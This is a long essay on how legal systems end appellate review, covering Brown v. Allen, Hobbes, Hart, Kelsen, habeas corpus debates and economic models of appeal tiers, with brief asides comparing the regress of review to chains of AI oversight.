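# Final authorities: how appellate hierarchies end review, and whether AI oversight can end the same way

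## What is a court of last resort, and what regress does it end?

A court of last resort is a court whose rulings on a given kind of question cannot be appealed. Most legal systems arrange their courts in tiers. A trial court hears the witnesses and decides the case, one or more appeal courts may replace that decision with their own (a reversal), and a supreme court or its equivalent sits at the top. Once the top court has ruled, or the losing side has run out of chances to reach it, the decision is final, meaning that no further appeal can change it. Which court is last can depend on the question. In the United States, each state's highest court is the last resort on that state's law, and the U.S. Supreme Court is the last resort on federal law.

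Appeals exist because judges make mistakes. But appeal judges make mistakes too, so the reason for checking the trial judge is also a reason to check them, and then to check whoever checks them. Thomas Hobbes used this regress of review to argue for a sovereign whom nobody may judge. Engineers who use one AI system to supervise another face the same regress, since the question of who should supervise applies to the supervising system too.

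A chain of review can only go on forever, loop back on itself, or stop. If it goes on forever, nobody gets a decision to act on. If it loops, with the first reviewer checking the last, the losing side can always ask for another review. If it stops, the last reviewer decides without a further check. Courts stop the chain by rule. The legal system chooses a final court and, for that court's decisions, gives up the premise that every fallible decision needs a check, so it doesn't have to find judges who need no checking. How many tiers to allow before the final court is a separate question, and scholars have built models of it. In *Kath v. Brown* (1909), the judges of Washington's highest court turned away a litigant who had already had his day in court. They called their bar on further attacks "a rule of necessity", since without it their judgments would not be final.

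### How a case closes

A prosecution in North Carolina illustrates most of the devices that end review. Around 1950 the state's courts convicted Clyde Brown, a black man, of raping a white woman, and sentenced him to death. The Federal Judicial Center's teaching guide *Brown v. Allen* (2020) recounts his claims that police had beaten a confession out of him and that racism had tainted jury selection. Three tiers of courts could hear these claims: the trial court, the Supreme Court of North Carolina and the U.S. Supreme Court.

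Each step up has a time limit, and missing it can end a case without a higher court considering whether the decision was right. Brown got his appeal heard, but two other men under sentence of death, both named Daniels and both 17 when police arrested them, did not. Their trial judge had given their lawyers 60 days to serve a statement of the case on the prosecutor. On the sixtieth day, the lawyers phoned his office and learned that he was out of town. His office received the papers the next day. North Carolina's highest court had discretion to hear the appeal anyway, but dismissed it. Justice Hugo Black recounted these events in his dissent in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that eventually covered all these prisoners, and added that no appellate court had ever ruled on the Daniels men's claim of racial discrimination.

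Brown lost his state appeal on the merits, and North Carolina had no higher court to offer him. On questions of state law, that ended the matter everywhere. Justice Robert Jackson described how firm this boundary is in his own opinion in *Brown*. A federal judge had ruled that the California courts had misapplied California law in the case of a prisoner called Wells. California's highest court kept to its reading, and the federal judge then conceded that he had to take California law from the California courts. (He voided the conviction on a federal ground instead.)

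Brown's remaining claims rested on the federal Constitution, so he could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to hear them. Since 1925 the justices have had broad discretion over which appeals they take, an arrangement called discretionary review. The losing party petitions for a writ of certiorari, an order that calls the case up, and the Court hears it only if four of the nine justices agree. In Brown's case the Court declined, with two justices noting their dissent. A refusal leaves the judgment below standing, but as Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in a 1950 memorandum, it "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case" and means only that fewer than four justices thought review desirable. The other justices may have found the question unimportant, or had conflicting reasons that they never disclosed.

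Time limits apply here as well. A state conviction normally becomes final 90 days after the state's highest court affirms it, according to Prison Legal News' *Habeas Hints Retroactivity Cunningham and Beyond*, because the time to petition the U.S. Supreme Court has then passed. The Supreme Court, however, enforces its own deadlines. In 1957 it granted a rehearing that it had earlier denied, and a dissenting justice objected that the same request from a party would have come too late under the Court's rules, but no higher court could hear his objection.

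A party can try to reopen a dispute by appealing or by filing a new lawsuit. Res judicata blocks the new lawsuit by barring parties from relitigating a matter already finally decided between them. The usual justification is that "endless litigation leads to chaos" (Vestal, *Preclusion / Res Judicata Variables*). Kovarsky (2016), in *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment*, distinguishes two versions. Claim preclusion, or res judicata in the narrow sense, stops a party from bringing the same claim again on any theory the party could have argued the first time. Collateral estoppel is narrower still and stops a party from contesting an issue it actually litigated and lost.

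The rule applies even when the earlier judgment looks mistaken. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), a case in Open Casebook's *Former Adjudication*, several plaintiffs had lost similar suits against the same defendants. Some appealed and won. A federal appeals court then let those who had not appealed try again, because the first group's success suggested that they should have won too. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the original judgment still bound the plaintiffs who had not appealed.

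### Jackson's concurrence in *Brown v. Allen*

If Brown's case had been a civil suit, the refusal of certiorari would have ended it. But prisoners can also petition for a writ of habeas corpus, by which a court examines whether their detention is lawful. The petition opens a separate civil case and isn't an appeal. In 1867 Congress gave federal courts the power to hear such petitions from state prisoners, chiefly so that formerly enslaved people could challenge unfair trials. For decades federal judges used the power sparingly and asked little more than whether the state court had jurisdiction. From the 1920s they began to examine more closely whether the trial had been fair.

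The federal district court dismissed Brown's petition because the state courts had already decided the issues. A federal appeals court affirmed, partly on the ground that the Supreme Court's earlier refusal to hear the case had settled them. This time the Supreme Court took the case, and on February 9, 1953 it upheld the denial of relief by six votes to three, in seven opinions that are not entirely consistent. It also held that state rulings on federal questions did not bind federal district judges, and that those judges should give a denial of certiorari no weight. Frankfurter's argument relied on the statute and did not depend on federal judges being wiser. If a state court's ruling on a constitutional claim bound federal judges, he argued, then "the State court would have the final say", and Congress had provided in 1867 that it should not.

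Jackson agreed with the result but little else. He thought the U.S. Supreme Court had let habeas become an extra tier of review with no end. He counted 127 petitions against state convictions in the federal district courts in 1941 and 541 in 1952. In New Hampshire and South Dakota, repeat filers had accounted for half. California had sentenced a man named Adamson to death in 1944, and he was still litigating in 1949, after the Supreme Court had heard his appeal and affirmed. The chief justices of the states had protested in a formal resolution, saying that only the U.S. Supreme Court should be able to review a final judgment of a state's highest court.

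Only 1.8 percent of the petitions succeeded in 1952. Jackson thought the low figure condemned the procedure, because a judge who has to search a haystack for a needle may decide that the needle isn't worth finding. A defender could reply that, if the 1.8 percent is a share of the same 541 petitions, about ten prisoners succeeded that year after every earlier tier had let their convictions stand.

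In the middle of this complaint, Jackson wrote the famous lines "We are not final because we are infallible ..." He had just argued that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some percentage of the decisions. In his view, this reflects a difference in outlook between two sets of people and doesn't prove that the higher court does better justice. A "super-Supreme Court", he wrote, would reverse a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts.

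Jackson's claim about the super-Supreme Court is a conjecture, and he gave no figures for it, but the reasoning holds up within limits. If two courts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 32 cases out of 100, and each will be right in 16 of those. The higher court would reverse almost a third of the cases it saw, and half of its reversals would replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the higher court's accuracy were 90 percent, it would reverse 26 cases, and 18 of those reversals would correct an error. Whether reversals improve accuracy overall therefore depends on whether the higher court is better at the question, which can't be determined from the reversal rate alone. On questions of fact, Jackson thought appeal judges were usually worse placed, because the trial judge had watched the witnesses and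 spent far more time on the case.

Jackson's sentence about infallibility uses "infallible" in two senses. The first is the ordinary sense of never being mistaken, and Jackson denies that this is what makes the justices final. In the second half of the sentence, the word can only mean that nobody has the authority to declare them mistaken. The Court has that legal status entirely because it is at the end of the chain, so a much worse court in the same place would have it too.

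*A Consoling Thought for Those Who Lose in the Supreme Court*, a post on the lawyers' blog Appellate Law NJ, notes that people often read the line as a confession of judicial modesty. Jackson used that modesty to argue for ending review sooner. If another layer of review doesn't reliably bring more justice, state court decisions should usually stand. He would have made a denial of certiorari binding in the prisoner's own case, and would have closed the lower federal courts to nearly everyone except prisoners whom the state had given no real chance to raise the claim.

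In *Fay v. Noia* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "conventional notions of finality" in criminal cases could not defeat the federal policy of protecting constitutional rights. Later decisions and a 1996 statute narrowed habeas so far that, in Kovarsky's assessment, a state conviction is now harder to reopen than a civil judgment. The scope of the remedy is still disputed, and *Habeas, History, and Hermeneutics* (Siegel, 2022) responds to a proposal by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch to shrink it radically. Congress and the justices have moved the stopping point in both directions since 1867, as one might expect, because they set it by rule.

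### Three things called finality

Lawyers and commentators use "final" in at least three senses, and it is easy to take Jackson's sentence about one sense and apply it to another. In the simplest sense, a judgment is final between its parties. It settles who goes to prison or who owes the money, and res judicata protects that finality.

A ruling's authority as precedent is a separate matter. Under stare decisis, courts follow the legal rules set in earlier cases, so a ruling can affect people who had no part in the original dispute. Jackson used this distinction to explain denials of certiorari. As precedent, he wrote, a denial should have "no significance whatever", but in the case itself it lets the judgment stand with all its consequences for the litigants. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear a tax case, and Justice John Paul Stevens again discussed what such a denial means.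 A colleague replied in a footnote that Jackson had answered the point 25 years earlier.

A court can also overturn a precedent without undoing the judgments that relied on it. Under *Teague v. Lane* (1989), a prisoner whose conviction is already final generally can't benefit from a new rule of criminal procedure, as Prison Legal News explains. Courts apply the new rule in later trials, but most people convicted under the old rule stay in prison.

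A broader claim is that a court has the last word on what a constitution means, for legislators, presidents and voters as well as for litigants and lower courts. Jackson accepted part of it, since he thought that federal law could be supreme and uniform only with "a centralized source of authority". But he also complained that any state conviction which a majority of the justices disliked "thereby becomes unconstitutional". A governor can obey a judgment against him, expect every judge in the country to follow the ruling, and still believe that the justices misread the constitution, because neither res judicata nor stare decisis requires him to change his mind. Jackson's sentence explains why nobody can reverse the Court in a given case, but it gives very little support to the idea that everyone else must adopt the Court's reading.

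### Settlement and certification

North Carolina executed Brown and the three other prisoners within months of the decision. The Federal Judicial Center points out that the justices had almost never discussed whether the men were guilty. The judgment bound everyone even though three justices thought it was wrong. Two of those three saw clear evidence of racist jury selection in every trial.

Settlement ends a dispute with a decision that everyone treats as binding, whether or not it is correct. Certification establishes that a decision or a system is correct or safe. A court of last resort settles disputes by being last, but to certify its decisions it would need evidence of its own accuracy, which its rank doesn't provide. For two neighbours who disagree about a boundary, settlement may be most of what they want, because either line will do once both respect it. An engineer who asks whether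 a bridge will hold, or whether an AI system is safe to run, wants certification, which a rule about who decides last can't provide.

*The Theories of Federal Habeas Corpus* (Evan Tsen Lee, 1994) sets out the law professor Paul Bator's 1963 argument that courts cannot guarantee their decisions are correct. Even if a legal question has a correct answer, Bator wrote, "we can never be assured that any particular tribunal" has found it, because we can always ask again whether the judges applied the right rule. He therefore thought it naive to call a prisoner's detention lawful only if the court that convicted him was actually right. Bator admitted that repeated litigation might come closer to the truth, but he thought the drawbacks outweighed that benefit. Judges would do the same work twice, state judges would feel less responsible if someone else made the final decision, and the threat of punishment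 would weaken if punishment never became final. He wanted federal judges to ask only whether the state courts had given the prisoner a full and fair hearing.

On Lee's account of this theory, a federal habeas court would not help even a prisoner who could prove her innocence if her trial had been fair. She would have to ask the governor for clemency. Judge Henry Friendly would have let federal courts intervene for a prisoner with a plausible showing of innocence. Justice William Brennan went further and wanted a federal forum for every constitutional error that was not harmless. The three positions differ on how much checking a legal system owes a prisoner before it settles the case, but under each of them the final decision would still rest with a judge who can be wrong.

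Bator's premise is about certainty, but plenty of evidence is worth having even when it is not conclusive. A reliable alibi that turns up after the last appeal still counts against the verdict, even if no court can hear it.

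## Does a decision become right by being final?

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that some authority has to go unjudged. Among the opinions that he thinks destroy states is the view that whoever holds sovereign power must obey the civil laws. Anyone who sets the laws above the sovereign, he argues, also sets a judge above him with the power to punish him, and that judge is then a new sovereign. But if the old sovereign needed a judge, so does the new one, "and so continually without end, to the confusion and dissolution of the Commonwealth."

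For Hobbes, the sovereign's finality means that no subject may call him to account, but he can still be wrong. In chapter 18 Hobbes allows that a sovereign can act iniquitously. He denies only that the sovereign can wrong his subjects in the strict sense, because they have authorised everything he does. In chapter 26 he adds that any judge, the sovereign included, may misjudge what equity requires. He writes that "no man's error becomes his own law", so a judge who notices his mistake must decide the next such case differently.

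Jean Hampton reconstructed the regress argument in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). People without a government fight because they have no common judge, and a government fixes this only if it can decide any quarrel that might start the fighting again. If a constitution limits the ruler, someone will eventually claim that he has broken it. If the ruler decides that claim, the limit constrains him only as far as he likes. If each subject decides it for himself, they have no common judge on the question most likely to start a war. If a third party decides it, that party is the real ruler, and the same options come up again for any limit on its power. A written text can't settle the claim alone, because somebody has to interpret it. On this reconstruction, the chain of judges can end only with a ruler who decides everything, including the extent of his own power.

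*Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012), a chapter on her reading of Hobbes, compares the resulting relation between ruler and subjects to that of master and slave, since the subjects give up all their rights. Hampton thinks Hobbes can't reach this conclusion from his own premises. He lets a subject resist anyone who comes to kill him, even to carry out a lawful sentence. So each subject goes on judging whether obedience endangers his life, and the ruler has power only while enough of them judge that it doesn't. Hobbes's argument was supposed to replace this private judgment. Hampton opens *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from her 1986 book, by remarking that readers rarely come away from *Leviathan* as convinced absolutists.

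### From one final decision to one unlimited ruler

Someone who accepts Hobbes's premises about human quarrels can still reject his last step. To end every dispute, a state needs a final decider for each question. Hobbes concludes that it needs a single decider who is final on all of them. That doesn't follow, because different questions can have different final deciders, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one.

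The United States divides finality in this way, and not only between state and federal courts. The president has the final say on most pardons for federal crimes, and the Senate has it on impeachment trials. Walter Nixon, a federal judge whom the Senate had removed from office, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review his removal because a committee, rather than the full Senate, had heard the evidence. In 1993 the Court refused to rule on his complaint because the Constitution gives the Senate the "sole Power to try all Impeachments".

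Hobbes would have replied that bodies with separate powers will quarrel over the boundaries between them, and that whoever settles those quarrels can award every question to himself. In Walter Nixon's case, the Supreme Court itself decided whether it had the power to rule. But this power is much narrower than sovereignty. The Court could not have tried the impeachment or chosen the next judge, and it could not even raise the question until somebody sued. A body with the last word on who decides could abuse that power, but it would need other people to go along with the abuse.

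*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* makes a similar case more cautiously, arguing that a complex system like the American one may escape Hobbes's dilemma if determinate rules govern it and the power to enforce follows the power to decide. If the rules don't specify which of two bodies decides, or the army backs the wrong one, the parties face roughly the dilemma Hobbes described.

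The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked an earlier step, the claim that a law over the sovereign puts a superior over him. In chapter 4 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that a limit on a legislature can be part of the definition of what counts as legislating, rather than a duty the legislature owes to anyone. If a constitution requires a two-thirds majority for some kind of law, a bill that gets 60 percent fails in the way a will fails when it lacks a required witness. Nobody has to punish the legislature. A judge may still have to declare the bill void, so Hart hasn't removed the need for a final decision, but he has shown that the person who makes it can have a narrow role.

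### Hart's scorer

In chapter 7 of the same book, Hart considers the claim that a supreme court's decisions can't be wrong because nobody can correct them. Saying that such a court erred changes no one's rights, so the distinction between finality and infallibility can seem pedantic, and it can be tempting to say that the law is whatever the court says it is.

Hart answers with the example of a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then, to avoid disputes, they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' opinions about the score no longer count officially, but the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it as well as he can. If he misapplies it, his ruling is still wrong even though it stands.

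A decision can be final and still be wrong, as a baseball call in 2010 showed. Armando Galarraga of the Detroit Tigers had retired 26 batters in a row and needed one more for a perfect game, one of the rarest feats in the sport. The last batter hit a ground ball, and Galarraga reached first base with the ball before the runner got there. Umpire Jim Joyce called the runner safe. Replays showed that the runner was out, and Joyce admitted it after the game. The commissioner declined to change the call, so the records don't list a perfect game.

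Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. Joyce's confession would make no sense in such a game, because he would have had nothing to get wrong. A player who said "that was out" could only be predicting what the umpire would announce. The umpire couldn't use the rule as guidance either, because any answer he gave would be correct. Real umpires and judges do consult the rules, and the people watching them can apply the same rule to the same play.

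Hart's argument doesn't require a rule with an answer for every case. He thought that legal rules have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where judges have to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he contrasted law with scorer's discretion without denying that judges have discretion. He said that courts make rules in the fringe, and claimed only that this doesn't turn all adjudication into the scorer's game. His argument is therefore weakest for the cases supreme courts usually take, which tend to be the ones where the rule is unclear. In those cases, a dissenter may have excellent reasons and still be unable to point to a settled rule that the majority broke.

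A game can continue despite some bad calls, and Hart says they count as much as the good ones. But if they become frequent, or the scorer announces that he no longer cares about the rule, either the players stop accepting his rulings or they are now playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". Nobody can say exactly when this happens. For a court, it would depend on whether judges still treat the rules as binding.

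The scorer's rulings are final only because the players accept a rule that makes them final. Hart's account of courts has the same structure. Judges and other officials identify the law by certain shared tests, and they treat this practice, which he calls the rule of recognition, as a standard for criticising one another. Rules that pass those tests make particular courts final. Nothing above the rule of recognition makes it valid, and Hart thinks it is a mistake to look for something that does. He compares the search to asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for the metre, is itself a correct metre. So the regress ends in a fact about how officials behave.

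Critics point out that this looks circular, because legal rules determine who counts as an official. A defender can avoid the circularity by first identifying the people whom most of the population in fact obeys. Hart also admits that courts sometimes decide unforeseen questions about the ultimate rule, and that others accept their authority to do so only afterwards. "Here all that succeeds is success," he writes. Hart thereby concedes something to Hobbes's realism, but an official can accept a court's authority without agreeing that it reasoned well.

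### Kelsen on unlawful decisions that are law

Hans Kelsen, the jurist who helped to draft Austria's constitution of 1920, had more trouble than Hart explaining how a wrong decision can still be legally valid. In his theory, a legal norm is valid only because a higher norm authorised somebody to make it. A judgment gets its validity from a statute, the statute from a constitution, and the first constitution from a "basic norm" that lawyers have to presuppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains. In an essay translated as *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, Kelsen calls legality "nothing more than the relation of conformity" between a lower level of law and a higher one. On this view, a judgment that contradicts the statute should not be law at all. Yet bailiffs will enforce it, and if it comes from a court of last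 resort, no court will set it aside.

Kelsen can explain why a decision based on a mistake of fact still conforms to the law. In his formulation, as Burazin (2021) describes it, a typical legal norm provides that if the competent court *finds* that a person has committed theft, the court ought to order a punishment. Because the condition is the court's finding, an innocent woman whom the court finds guilty satisfies it just as a thief does, and her sentence conforms to the higher norm even though she took nothing.

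This doesn't help with mistakes of law, where the court punishes something the statute permits or imposes a sentence it forbids. For these, Kelsen proposed what commentators call alternative authorization. He argued that when a legal order makes a court's decisions final, it gives the court both the power to decide as the statute directs and the power to decide otherwise with binding effect. The unlawful decision is valid under the second power. He treated unconstitutional statutes the same way. Turhan (2020) writes that, on Kelsen's view, such a statute remains valid until the constitutional court annuls it. *Validity and Correctness in Kelsen's Theory of Legal Interpretation* identifies his target as the traditional belief that interpretation leads to a single right answer. Kelsen rejected that belief. He saw a statute as a frame with room for several decisions, and he accepted that a court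 can also make valid law outside the frame.

But if the court may either follow the statute or depart from it, every possible decision falls under one power or the other. The statute then no longer binds the court, because a duty must be possible to breach. The court would be playing scorer's discretion, and so would a legislature under its constitution. Turhan suggests that one may call these doctrines either "realistic" or "irrationalist".

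Kelsen answered that the two alternatives are unequal. The legal order marks the second as inferior by providing a way to annul such decisions or by punishing the officials who make them. This works well for a trial court, whose unlawful judgment is valid but open to reversal. It hardly works for a court of last resort, because no higher court can annul the decision and legal systems rarely punish judges for bad rulings. *Between holism and realism* defends alternative authorization and finds weaknesses in the main arguments against it. Still, Hart's account seems to reach the same result more simply. It needs one rule that the court must apply the statute and another that its decision binds the parties either way. A court can break the first rule and its decision will still be binding under the second. Kelsen could not take this approach because he made a decision's validity depend on its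 having followed from the norm above it.

### How much should a system recheck?

If a final decision can be wrong, a legal system has to choose how hard to look for errors. Roger Berkowitz's *Error-Centricity, Habeas Corpus, and The Rule of Law* opens on August 10, 1927, when lawyers for the anarchists Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti went to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's summer house to ask for a writ of habeas corpus. A Massachusetts jury had convicted both men of murder, and the state planned to execute them that evening. State law let only the trial judge, Webster Thayer, who was accused of prejudice against them, rule on the merits of their appeal. Holmes privately doubted the conviction but refused the writ, and Massachusetts executed the men later that month.

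Holmes had explained his position in *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), a case about black men whom Arkansas had sentenced to death after a mob surrounded the courthouse. The trial took about 45 minutes, and the jury deliberated for less than five. Holmes wrote that "mere mistakes of law" would not justify habeas, but that it was different if the whole proceeding was "a mask". He thought Sacco and Vanzetti's trial was flawed but not a sham. Berkowitz also quotes a letter in which Holmes says that justice isn't his job: "My job is to play the game according to the rules."

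Paul Bator's 1963 article, *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners*, turned a similar attitude into a theory. Bator started from the premise that no court can be sure it has decided correctly. If a state could lawfully hold a prisoner only when the courts had been right, the prisoner could keep asking for another judge to check for as long as he stayed in prison. Bator concluded that if a conviction is ever to be final, its lawfulness must rest partly on the legal system having given some court the job of deciding. He thought the most anyone could do was design procedures that make a correct result acceptably likely.

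Under Bator's test of a full and fair hearing, a federal judge would look for defects such as a mob in the courtroom, a bribed judge or a state that gave the prisoner no real chance to raise his claim. If there were none, the state courts' answer would stand, even on whether the police had beaten a confession out of the prisoner. Bator thought a system that never closes a case is no longer humane and shows only "anxiety and a desire for immobility".

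Bator's regress argument shows that checking has to stop somewhere, but not whether it should stop before or after a federal court reviews the case. His other arguments, about cost and the morale of state judges, have to settle that. Judges also err about whether a hearing was adequate. In 1915, the Supreme Court refused to free Leo Frank, whom a Georgia jury had convicted of murder while a hostile crowd gathered outside. The majority thought the process was adequate because the state's highest court had considered and rejected the claim of mob influence. Holmes dissented. Georgia's governor doubted Frank's guilt and commuted his death sentence, and then a mob took Frank from prison and lynched him. Sacco and Vanzetti's case raises a similar difficulty, since it isn't obvious that a procedure is adequate when only the judge accused of prejudice may weigh the appeal.

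State prisoners filed 984 federal habeas petitions in 1961 and 4,664 in 1965, according to the courts' administrative office. In his 1970 article *Is Innocence Irrelevant?*, the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly proposed that a prisoner who complains of a constitutional error should usually also have to make a "colorable" (plausible) claim of innocence. The prisoner would have to show a fair probability that, on all the evidence, the jury would have had a reasonable doubt. That evidence would include anything new, anything the trial judge had wrongly excluded, and anything the police had obtained illegally, with allowance for its reliability. An unlawful search doesn't make a gun less reliable as evidence, but torture may make a confession worthless.

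Friendly's proposal would mostly have denied review to the guilty, though people often remember it for helping the innocent. He required a prisoner to raise innocence in addition to a constitutional claim. He waived that requirement when the criminal process itself had broken down, as when the defendant had no lawyer or a mob controlled the court. He also waived it for claims based on facts outside the trial record that no appeal could have reached, and where the state had provided no proper way to raise a defence. So Friendly kept most of Bator's concern with process and added a concern with whether the right person was in prison.

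The Supreme Court later borrowed from both men. In *Stone v. Powell* (1976), it barred federal habeas for claims about illegal searches if the state had given the prisoner a full and fair chance to litigate them, which is Bator's test applied to a single right. In *Schlup v. Delo* (1995), it allowed a prisoner who had broken the procedural rules to have his constitutional claim heard if he could show that, given all the evidence, probably no reasonable juror would have convicted him. Neither case settled what happens to a prisoner who has new evidence of innocence but no complaint about his trial. Leonel Herrera was in that position in 1993, after witnesses swore that his dead brother had committed the murder for which Texas had condemned him. The Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that a truly persuasive showing of innocence would make an execution unconstitutional. It found that Herrera's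 fell far short and pointed to clemency as the traditional remedy, and Texas executed him that year.

Judge Diane Wood (2020), in *The Enduring Challenges for Habeas Corpus*, revisits Friendly's article and suggests that federal courts should hear claims like Herrera's. That goes beyond anything Friendly proposed, though his title arguably implies it. *Legal Innocence and Federal Habeas* (2018) starts from the same article but focuses on prisoners who did what the prosecutor said, when the law, properly read, didn't make it a crime. Friendly's standard of factual doubt fits these prisoners badly because the error concerns the statute, so no new witness could help them.

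Other lawyers reject innocence as the test. They think some rights need a second forum because the first can't be trusted with them. *The Misadventures of State Postconviction Remedies* traces federal habeas in the years around *Brown v. Allen* to dismay at the arbitrary and even brutal way state authorities handled defendants. In *Fay v. Noia*, the U.S. Supreme Court let federal judges hold their own hearings and find the facts afresh, even when the state court's decision had depended entirely on the facts. Speaking at a New York University colloquium in 1988, Graham Hughes described the opposing view that prisoners will always want to reopen their cases and will tie up the courts interminably unless judges curb them. One way to curb them is to refuse any claim they could have raised in the state courts but didn't.

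Each side has also argued that history supports it. Bator said the older cases supported him, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch now contend that habeas traditionally reached only prisoners whose sentencing court lacked jurisdiction. *Habeas Myths, Past and Present* calls this a myth that serves a particular set of goals. Siegel also rejects the justices' account, and adds that Congress has displaced any such principle by statute. If so, the old practice would not settle the matter even if the justices had described it correctly.

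Bator's regress doesn't refute the case for a second forum, because that case requires federal judges to make different mistakes from state judges, not to be infallible. If the state judges of the 1940s tended to overlook racist jury selection because they shared the local attitudes behind it, another such judge would probably have missed it too. A federal judge, with life tenure and no local election to win, might have caught it. Whether federal judges were better at this is a factual question, and the answer could differ between Mississippi in 1950 and Mississippi today.

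## How many levels of review are worth having?

Adding a higher court makes sense if it corrects enough errors to justify its cost. How many it corrects depends on which losing parties appeal and how often the court gets the answer right.

Suppose a share e of trial decisions is wrong. The losing party appeals at rate w if the decision was wrong and at rate r if it was right. The appeal court corrects a wrong decision with probability k, and it replaces a right decision with a wrong one with probability i. After one round of appeals, the share of wrong decisions is:

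e − e·w·k + (1 − e)·r·i

The second term is the errors the court corrects, and the third is the errors it introduces. Using the result as the new e gives the share after another round.

The table tracks 1,000 cases using invented figures: e = 0.20, w = 0.6, r = 0.2, k = 0.7, i = 0.1 and a combined cost to everyone involved of $10,000 per appeal.

| Round of appeals | Appeals brought | Wrong decisions left | Net errors removed | Cost per error removed |
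|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | – | – |
| First | 280 | 132 | 68 | $41,000 |
| Second | 253 | 94 | 38 | $66,000 |
| Third | 238 | 73 | 21 | $111,000 |
| Fourth | 229 | 61 | 12 | $192,000 |

Over three rounds of appeal, the error rate falls from 20 percent to 13.2, then 9.4, then 7.3. With more rounds it approaches about 4.5 percent, because at that level each round introduces as many errors as it corrects. A trial court that was wrong only 3 percent of the time would do better with no appeals, since one round would raise the error rate to about 3.7 percent.

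The best number of tiers depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. At $100,000 per error, the first two rounds of appeal are worth their cost and the third isn't, so the best system has three tiers (a trial court and two appeal courts). At $50,000 it has two tiers, and at $150,000 it has four. Engineers who build chains of AI oversight face a similar choice about the number of steps.

The formula overstates the benefit of appeals in some ways. It keeps k and i the same at every level, although the next court may also tend to miss the errors that survive one court. It also allows the losing party to appeal in every round, even if nobody appealed in the round before, whereas real courts treat a case as closed once the deadline passes. If those cases stay closed, the same figures give error rates of 13.2, 11.5 and 11.0 percent after one, two and three rounds. Of the 1,000 trial decisions,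 80 are wrong and go unappealed, so adding higher courts cannot correct them. Only 77 cases get to the second appeal court and 21 to the third. Appeals there remove errors almost as efficiently as at the first level, but 21 cases may be too few to justify setting up a court.

*Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2006) starts with a similar calculation of when another tier is desirable, based on how often losers appeal wrong decisions and how often appeals correct or introduce errors. The error rate depends heavily on the gap between w and r. If 40 percent of losers appealed whether or not the decision was wrong, the first round in the illustration would reduce the error rate only to 17.6 percent, and no number of rounds would bring it below 12.5 percent. If people who had rightly lost never appealed, the error rate would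 shrink towards zero with repeated rounds.

### What the losing party knows

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains appeals by the fact that losing litigants often have a good idea whether the court got the case wrong. If they decide whether to appeal, the legal system can use that knowledge, and the higher court has to hear only some of the cases. Spending the same money on better trials would spread it over every case, including those the trial court would have got right anyway. Kastellec (2017), in *The Judicial Hierarchy*, a review of this literature, adds that Shavell found appeals by litigants better than random checks of trial decisions.

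A fee can deter people who rightly lost from appealing without deterring those who wrongly lost. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the appeal court reverses 70 percent of wrong decisions and 10 percent of right ones. An appeal is then worth $70,000 to someone who wrongly lost and $10,000 to someone who rightly lost. If an appeal costs $5,000, both will bring one. If the court adds a $20,000 fee, only the person who wrongly lost will. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, shows that in general the cost plus the fee must lie between the appeal's value to someone who rightly lost and its value to someone who wrongly lost. If appeals are so expensive that even people who wrongly lost don't bring them, a subsidy can bring the cost down into that range.

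In practice, appeals don't separate people who wrongly lost from people who rightly lost as neatly as in this example. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that Americans bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters fail. Some may fail because the appeal court missed a real error, but a failure rate that high suggests that people who rightly lost also appeal. The example also omits a drawback of fees, which is that a fee high enough to stop a large company from pursuing a weak appeal may also stop a tenant from pursuing a strong one.

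The decision to appeal can depend on which side lost as well as on whether the court was wrong. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model what a litigant gives up by contesting the trial judgment. They find that this potential loss makes civil plaintiffs reluctant to appeal and defendants, including convicted ones, more willing. They also find that if losing parties are pessimistic enough about their chances, appeal courts will correct few errors.

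Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argued that Shavell's sorting would collapse if judges could treat the fact of an appeal as evidence of error. If only people who had wrongly lost appealed, an appeal judge could reverse every time without reading the briefs. Litigants would notice, and then everyone who lost would appeal. The state couldn't fix this by charging undeserving appellants more, because it can't tell who they are. Shavell had seen the problem and suggested that the rules of procedure should forbid judges to use this evidence. Schwartz answered that a judge who wants the right result would still do better by using it once the case was in front of her.

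In his reply, Shavell reported asking teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for an appeal judge to cite the fact that a party appealed as a reason for her decision. This is good evidence about what judges can write in an opinion, but weaker evidence about what influences them, since a judge could privately draw an inference from the appeal and cite something else.

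Schwartz also thought that Shavell had undervalued more accurate trials. In Shavell's model, losers could choose whether to appeal, but the number of trials was fixed. If people also choose whether to sue, more accurate trials might discourage weak lawsuits, and the savings would pay for some of the added accuracy. Shavell replied that even if only deserving plaintiffs sued, trial courts could still get the damages wrong, so appeal courts would still have errors to correct.

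### Screening appeals and deterring errors

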